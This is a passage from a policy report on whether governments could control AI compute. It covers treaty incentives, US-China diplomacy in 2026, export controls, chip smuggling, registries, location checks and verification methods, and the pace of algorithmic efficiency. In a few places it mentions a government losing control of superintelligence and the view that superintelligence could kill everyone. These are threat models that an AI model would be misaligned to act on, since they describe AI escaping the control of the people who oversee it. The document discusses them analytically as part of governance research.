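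This works only if the honest state can get its chips back. That would be easier if the authority left chips in their owners' countries, so states would be more willing to join, but a dishonest state could also seize the chips on its territory more easily. The parties could reduce the risk by handing over a tenth of their chips at a time, so that nobody would lose much if the other side cheated early on.

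How much A could lose matters as much as how good the inspectors are. If A thinks that a rival with superintelligence could end its independence, the worst outcome might deserve a score of −10 instead of 0. With inspectors who catch 80% of cheats, A would then need to be about 61% confident in B. Governments that take advanced AI more seriously may thus find a deal harder to accept. MIRI, whose draft treaty would halt the development of superintelligence, would instead dispute the score of 4 for cheating. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, cheating would gain nothing, and two governments that both believed this would have little reason to cheat. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty is feasible is over whether governments could come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone.

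The example also treats the two states as equals, which the United States and China are not. Suppose the United States expects 3.5 from a race and China expects 0.5, while a deal would still give them 3 each. The United States would refuse the deal even if inspections were perfect. But the deal is worth 6 in total and the race only 4, so China could give the United States something else worth 1 point, and both would do better than in a race. Such side payments have worked before. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, after richer countries set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for the change.

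China could offer minerals such as gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The United States could offer computing power in return. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting overseas data centres. But a country can cut off minerals or rented computing at any time, while a lead in AI may be impossible to recover once lost.

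Taiwan would want protection more than money. Many Taiwanese see their chip factories as a reason for other countries to defend the island, so a treaty that closed or moved the factories would have to provide another reason. An American defence guarantee might be enough, but China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that contained one.

Countries that stayed outside an agreement could also profit from it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would also put it behind Finland, Canada and India. A licensing scheme that added a year to American projects could therefore send investors abroad. The scheme's members could respond by refusing chips to countries outside it, but only if Taiwan and the other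 suppliers cooperated.

Many countries have little compute to lose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at under 5%, and found no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Such countries might welcome a share in a common pool. They would have a majority in a world body but few chips to contribute.

### What governments have agreed so far

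Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, but neither government promised to limit, share or declare any compute. In Washington in September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet.

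Two days before that summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). Analysts nevertheless thought the summit useful because its working groups might stop disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, when VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that the two sides mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

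On 15 November the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain initiative, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, secure supply hubs and the security of AI (full text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026). The signatories did not agree to limit their compute or to put any of it under common control.

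Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the main chip manufacturer and the only maker of its most important machines, did not sign the declaration. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the wider initiative, and notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused.

Pax Silica's purpose is also very different from that of international control. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs it, described it as part of a plan to win the AI race, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of blockading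 the AI supply chain. The State Department had said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country. A coalition of chip suppliers could still become the basis for a wider agreement, but China would have to believe that it could join on fair terms.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account also mentioned closer cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation. Neither government has explained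 how anyone would check this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers one use of AI and doesn't limit how much compute either country can build.

Bessent also said that the race would continue and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on chips and on renting them remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own curbs on gallium and two other minerals. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Limits on compute would fit poorly with the themes Trump announced for that summit in 2025, which TRT World's *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit* (2025) lists as deregulation, affordable energy and new technologies.

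### How rivals might answer a bid for monopoly

A government might try to gain control of most of the world's AI compute without its rivals' consent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the rivals would sabotage the attempt. They would have a strong reason to do so, because the government could use superintelligence to dominate them, or could lose control of it, in which case they might die with everyone else.

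Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with espionage, then try covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with a model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. They think the United States and China are already in this position, and they criticise proposals for an American Manhattan Project for AI because a huge secret facility would be easy to notice and would provoke an attack. They object to a bid for monopoly but support some forms of control, and want governments to keep close track of AI chips.

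To keep the stand-off stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres away from cities and perhaps allow inspections. In the payoff example, sabotage deters cheating just as inspection does, because a state has no reason to cheat on an honest partner if it expects its rivals to stop it more than a third of the time. MAIM could therefore help bring about a treaty or enforce one.

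Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned MAIM's comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before the rival project succeeds, and it may not know when that will be, since a crucial improvement might be a few lines of code. If it waits for proof, it may act too late, but attacking sooner could start a war over a false alarm.

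Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state for long. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then started a larger, more secret programme. An AI developer can protect its models by keeping copies at several sites, but it can't replace a bombed cluster of several hundred thousand chips as quickly as Iran replaced its centrifuges.

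Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that during the 2026 war with the United States, the Iranian military publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the region rose nineteenfold. But American officials might not believe a Chinese threat to bomb a data centre in Texas, because China would take a far greater risk by attacking a country that, unlike the Emirates, has nuclear weapons. A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, although sabotage would probably cause a shorter delay.

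### What American law allows

American law would matter more than any other country's because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The leading case on presidential seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was due to begin within hours. Truman relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief rather than a particular statute. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. The government returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

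Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Courts today rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the president seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it, which put Truman in the weakest position. The ruling would therefore be a serious obstacle to a president who seized data centres without Congress's approval, but it would not stop Congress from authorising the seizure by law.

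The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives the US president some power over compute. The president can require companies to put defence orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. To control the general distribution of a product in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. A president could probably make that case for the newest AI chips. It is much less clear that the courts would let a president use the Act to ration nearly all cloud computing permanently.

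The Act also once let the government requisition property for defence, though Truman's lawyers thought the procedures too slow for the steel dispute. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so a president could now use the Act to direct new chips to a government project, but not to take ownership of the chips already in Google's data centres. Congress must also periodically renew most of the Act's powers, which gives it a chance to object.

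If Congress did authorise a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market value of the property. The rule covers movable goods as well as land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied it to a scheme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop. The rule also covers temporary seizures. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a wartime strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the court made it pay for one company's losses.

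Licensing would cost the government much less, because courts seldom order compensation when owners keep their property and can still use it profitably. A ban that made large clusters nearly worthless would be easier to challenge. Companies would presumably argue in court that Senator Sanders's tax on their stock amounted to a taking.

The US Senate would also have to approve any international treaty by a two-thirds majority, and both houses of Congress would probably have to pass a law to put it into effect. Opponents would have rich allies in the technology companies, whose shares many voters hold in their retirement savings.

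### What public ownership would cost

Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $577 billion at the H100's launch price of about $33,750. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026, including about $670 billion by the biggest American technology companies. Together, the two sums come to roughly $1.6 trillion.

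This estimate is rough. It values old chips as if they were new, and newer chips provide more computing power per dollar than the H100 did. Some of the 2026 spending will also go toward unfinished buildings. But the first figure leaves out the buildings and power equipment for the older chips.

Compensation would depend on what the data centres could earn as well as what they cost to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. The 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted would draw about 21 gigawatts, at 1.25 kilowatts each. That is as much as 210 such centres, which would be worth $2.1 trillion. This figure is probably too high, because newer chips use less power for the same work and older ones have fewer years left. Buying the companies whole would cost far more, about $14 trillion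 by Sanders's valuation.

Some advocates of international AI research call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's annual budget is roughly $1.5 billion, which would buy about 44,000 H100s at the launch price, or 0.3% of the installed stock. Buying the whole stock and the 2026 additions would take more than 1,000 years of that budget. An institution with CERN's budget could do useful safety research, but it could not own a meaningful share of the world's compute.

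The United States could borrow $1.6 trillion and repay some of it by renting out the chips. A new 100-megawatt centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A government would not get this income if it bought the chips to turn them off. Either way, the government would have to keep buying chips, because they go out of date quickly. To keep its share of a growing stock, it would have to match private spending of about $1 trillion a year, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces. This recurring cost makes licensing look much more practical than ownership, unless the main aim is to share the profits.

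### Whether a crisis would change minds

Supporters of government control can fairly reply that in a crisis, governments and companies have accepted measures they would otherwise have refused. President Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917, when wartime traffic had jammed them. He relied on a 1916 statute, and Congress guaranteed the owners their average income from the three years before June 1917. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920. Wilson's takeover had legal authority, compensation and an end date, the three things a takeover of data centres would most need.

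States have pooled control of strategic industries too. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel, the basic materials of war, under a common High Authority, though companies kept their mines and mills. West Germany had a strong reason to agree, because the Allies gave up their separate controls on Ruhr industry in return. That concession resembles the side payments in the example above, and the agreement is probably the most encouraging precedent for shared control of compute. But it followed a war that had killed tens of millions and left Germany under occupation.

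Smaller crises have tended to produce smaller concessions. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, but that September it signed a convention that required countries to report such accidents promptly. None of these agreements required any country to give up reactors or warheads. The AI incident channel is a similar measure. The Baruch Plan failed even after the bombing of Hiroshima, which was a greater shock than any of these crises.

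A crisis can also push a government to tighten its own control. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 Washington further restricted China's access to chips after allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. If an AI disaster forced governments to act within days, they would have to use existing laws and institutions. In the United States, the president would probably use the allocation powers of the Defense Production Act. An international authority would take longer to set up, unless governments had already negotiated its terms.

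## Can governments keep track of AI chips?

A government or authority that wants to control AI compute has to know where the chips are. Nobody has tried to track all of them, but since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China, and that effort is the closest thing to a real test of whether chips can be tracked. Enforcing these controls is harder than enforcing a treaty would be because China never agreed to them and has little reason to help, but it is also easier because American officials have mostly had to watch exports and could ignore the millions of chips at home.

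### Export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A company needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. BIS (2023) dropped the connection limit a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's processing performance but is still good at inference because it has plenty of fast memory.

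BIS also tightened controls further up the supply chain. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), and a month later it told chip factories to check more carefully who was behind the designs they received (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). By then TSMC had made more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei, according to Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Huawei had been on an American blacklist since 2019. Another company had apparently placed the orders, so even TSMC did not always know who its real customers were.

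The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to worldwide tracking. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips in all countries, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and import limits for many others, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The European Commission complained that it made some EU members second-tier countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

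The US government left other gaps open for diplomatic or commercial reasons. It blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a newer chip with as much processing performance as the H100, if the government got a quarter of the revenue. A September 2025 rule extended the blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 2027. The government also held off blacklisting more than 100 companies that it had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*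 (2026). The record of these controls therefore reflects political will as much as anyone's ability to find chips.

### The rule on rented chips

For years the controls barely restricted renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in another country, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later.

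Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and a data centre exceeds the limit with 758 H100s.

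That is a small cluster by industry standards. It fits in 95 servers and draws about a megawatt, though it is about 47 times the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would cover.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless every party involved is preapproved. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which BIS says "has never been enforced".

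BIS will depend largely on chip suppliers to find out who is renting. A supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

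The rule leaves several gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The limit applies to each data centre, or each group of linked ones, rather than to each customer. The rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, and an exporter can't tell from a sales contract whether the chips will be used only for that purpose.

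A company could also do a lot with just under 758 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 757 chips.

A court might strike down part of the rule. BIS earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not an export, and it supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already restricted some of these services. Companies that relied on the earlier advice will presumably object.

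### How many chips have got through

The best-known smuggling estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked largely from press reports about smugglers and their deals. Epoch AI's newer median of 660,000 H100-equivalents is compatible with the CNAS figure, because it measures computing power rather than the number of chips and covers every year through 2025. Epoch AI's range is also wide, with its highest figure more than five times its lowest.

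Courts have confirmed only a small part of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At the H100's launch price, $160 million would buy fewer than 5,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, over servers worth far more. They alleged that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. The charges are unproven, but inspectors under any future system for tracking chips would have to guard against dummy servers.

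BIS has few people to look for smugglers. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, enough to buy about 7,000 H100s. According to CNAS, a single BIS officer was responsible for export checks across Southeast Asia and Australasia. With so little enforcement, it is hard to say how much of the smuggling a serious effort would have stopped.

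The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how slowly the system can move. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments say an investigation into possible violations began in 2024. According to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026), an American official reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at a Malaysian data centre that year, and investigators worried that it might be sent on to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist the company until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later.

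No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says it obeys the export controls. After news of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned on the 23rd. The Chinese government calls the suspicion groundless, and Nvidia's board had said it saw no sign that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security.

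Experts also disagree about whether the blacklisting will make any difference. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS left out a designation that extends the ban to goods made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips made anywhere. If Tom's Hardware is right, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

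### The chips China makes itself

Smuggling would matter less if China could make enough good chips of its own, which foreign governments can't control through export licenses. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI chips in 2026. Its leading chip at the time, the 910C, contained two dies and had about 80% of an H100's processing performance. If Huawei used all 1.6 million dies in 910Cs, they would match the computing power of about 640,000 H100s.

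That would be a large increase for Huawei but a small share of world production. If the world's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents grew by a factor of 2.5 in a year, the increase would be almost 26 million, and Huawei would supply about 2.5% of it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire forecast that Huawei's output would fall further behind Nvidia's in 2026 and 2027, even though it was growing. These plans and forecasts date from 2025, and a breakthrough in Chinese lithography or memory would change them. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025 is about as large as a year of Huawei's planned production, so for now better enforcement could deprive China of a great deal of compute.

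### Registries and inspections

Under an agreement, governments would declare their chips and let others check. The simplest tool is a registry of all AI chips. The manufacturer would record each chip when it left the factory, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips TSMC made with the number owners declared, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks a country's accounts of nuclear material.

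Parts of such a registry exist. The November rule requires monthly reports that name the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the chip model and the quantity, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the reports cover only shipments to American companies in five countries. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. A worldwide registry would need little new technology, but every manufacturer, including Huawei, would have to cooperate.

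A registry would be weakest on chips that people bought before it began. Even for chips bought later, small errors in its records could hide a lot of compute. Missing 1% of the world's stock would mean missing 171,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025.

Random inspections can find such gaps without checking every chip. If owners have secretly removed a fraction f of the registered chips and inspectors ask to see n randomly chosen chips, they will find at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% are missing, a sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding a missing chip. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 300 checks would work almost as well for 17 million chips as for 100,000. To detect a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000.

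Inspectors would have to choose which chips to check and arrive before an owner could borrow replacements for missing ones. They would also need a reliable way to identify each chip, since a label on a server is weak evidence of what is inside. Inspections could start soon because they require no new technology. But inspectors who sample from a registry would miss any unregistered chips, and confirming a chip's location would not reveal whether it was training a forbidden model.

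### Finding hidden data centres

To find undeclared chips, governments would use satellites, electricity records and spies. Satellites can photograph the largest sites and detect their waste heat with infrared cameras. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of the largest AI data centres. A government could do this today, without anyone's consent, for sites that use hundreds of megawatts.

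Small sites are much harder to find. A cluster at the limit in the November rule uses about as much power as a large office building, and an electricity meter does not show what the power is for. But hiding 100,000 H100s would take 132 clusters of that size, each with its own staff. If each site independently had a 2% chance per year of being exposed by an informer or a suspicious utility company, there would be a 93% chance that at least one was exposed within a year. The 2% is invented, but the calculation illustrates why secrecy gets harder as a project grows. A project that needed only one small site would probably go undetected.

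A chip could also help prove where it is. In a location check, a trusted server sends a coded message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of China is more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than light.

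This method could soon be in wide use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install, and members of Congress have proposed making location checks compulsory for exported chips. The checks would reveal that a chip had moved or stopped responding, but an owner could blame a missing response on a fault. They would not reveal who was renting the chip, and someone who extracted its secret key could send replies from another location. The checks would also not work on older hardware that cannot sign a reply.

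### Checking what a chip has computed

Many proposed agreements would restrict what people do with chips but leave the chips where they are. Inspectors would have to confirm, for instance, that a cluster was being used to answer users' questions and not to train a new model. The cluster's owners would want to keep their models and data secret from the inspectors.

One solution uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. A device records a hash of the data entering and leaving a group of chips, and the owner keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick a few stretches of work at random. The owner reruns them on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and inspectors check that the results match the hashes. This lets them check whether the owner described the work truthfully without taking a copy of it. By the same sampling formula, if the owner described 300 stretches falsely, inspectors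 who recheck a random 1% of all stretches have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

Two runs of the same calculation can give slightly different results even when nobody cheats, because chips round numbers in different orders. A cheater could try to pass off a false result as one of these differences. Karvonen and colleagues reduced the problem in *DiFR* (2025) by using the same random seed for the original run and the check, which leaves little room for a model's output to vary. Their method could almost always detect within 300 tokens (fragments of words) that a provider had substituted a compressed version of a model. Training is harder to check than inference because small differences accumulate over a long run.

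The recording device could be part of the chip or separate from it. Nvidia's recent chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running, but their designers did not expect governments to attack the chips in their own data centres. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge such statements using equipment that cost under $1,000. A separate device on the network cables would be easier for both sides to inspect and could work with older chips. Either kind of device might also let an authority switch chips off remotely, which would create other dangers.

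*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, proposes combining security built into chips, two kinds of separate monitoring devices, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these devices. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are more optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they conclude that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

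An agreement can start with registries, inspectors and satellites while engineers work on devices that are harder to build. Governments could begin with rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on the number of chips at a site. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and they would be much less help in finding an undeclared cluster of 16 chips.

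### How much the controls have slowed China

Critics of export controls see the smuggling as proof that governments cannot contain chips. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had halved Nvidia's market share in China and encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had an obvious commercial interest, but Huawei does have a separate supply chain.

Others think the controls have worked fairly well despite the leaks. Before the 2023 revision, China and other restricted countries provided about 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. China now has roughly 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, including the chips it makes. China's share might have fallen somewhat anyway, because American companies increased their spending so quickly. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to praise American policy, said in 2024 that his company's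 problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a shortage of money.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate supports both sides. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 4% of the world's AI compute, so even a weakly enforced scheme kept the great majority of chips out of the forbidden market. But those smuggled chips also make up about a third of China's compute, and slightly more compute than SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. The comparison with SpaceXAI exaggerates what a buyer of smuggled chips can do, because the smuggled chips probably belong to many owners, while SpaceXAI's are in a few large clusters.

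Leaks on this scale are a nuisance for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because the rival still pays more, waits longer and gets fewer chips. They could be disastrous for an authority that has to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, since one project with enough chips would defeat the authority's purpose. It could tolerate losing 4% of the world's chips only if they stayed scattered, or if training a dangerous model still took far more chips than any one group could gather in secret.

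## How long would control of chips give control of AI?

Even if governments knew where every AI chip was and what it was computing, they would still have to decide which training runs to forbid. Most proposals set a limit in FLOP, but any such limit goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and the rest from better algorithms.

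### The same capability from less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure improvements by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency improves threefold in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

President Biden's executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform that many operations in 100 days. The table gives the compute needed in later years to match the capability of a model trained at that threshold, with the number of H100s for a 100-day run in brackets.

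| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 (9,800) | 1.1 × 10^25 (3,300) | 3.7 × 10^24 (1,100) |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 (4,900) | 2.8 × 10^24 (810) | 4.6 × 10^23 (140) |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 (1,800) | 3.9 × 10^23 (110) | 2.4 × 10^22 (7) |

At the middle rate, a run that now needs a large data centre would fit in 17 standard servers after three years. At the highest rate, it would fit in one server, which would be too small to count as a covered cluster under MIRI's draft treaty.

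The rate of 3 comes from older work, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The rate of 6 is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumes that C = k × ln(F) + b. Here F is the model's training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing large and small models from the same family, which share a training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

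The weak point is k, because Ho and colleagues had suitable data for only three model families, all made by Meta. Separately, the families give annual gains of 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" a slightly misleading name.

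The rate of 16 is the lower of two headline figures in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels, the analysis tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median was 16 times a year and a weighted average was about 60. The paper's best guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. After three years at 60 times a year, a single H100 could reproduce a 10^26 FLOP model in two weeks. That is hard to believe, and a good reason not to extrapolate the highest estimates very far.

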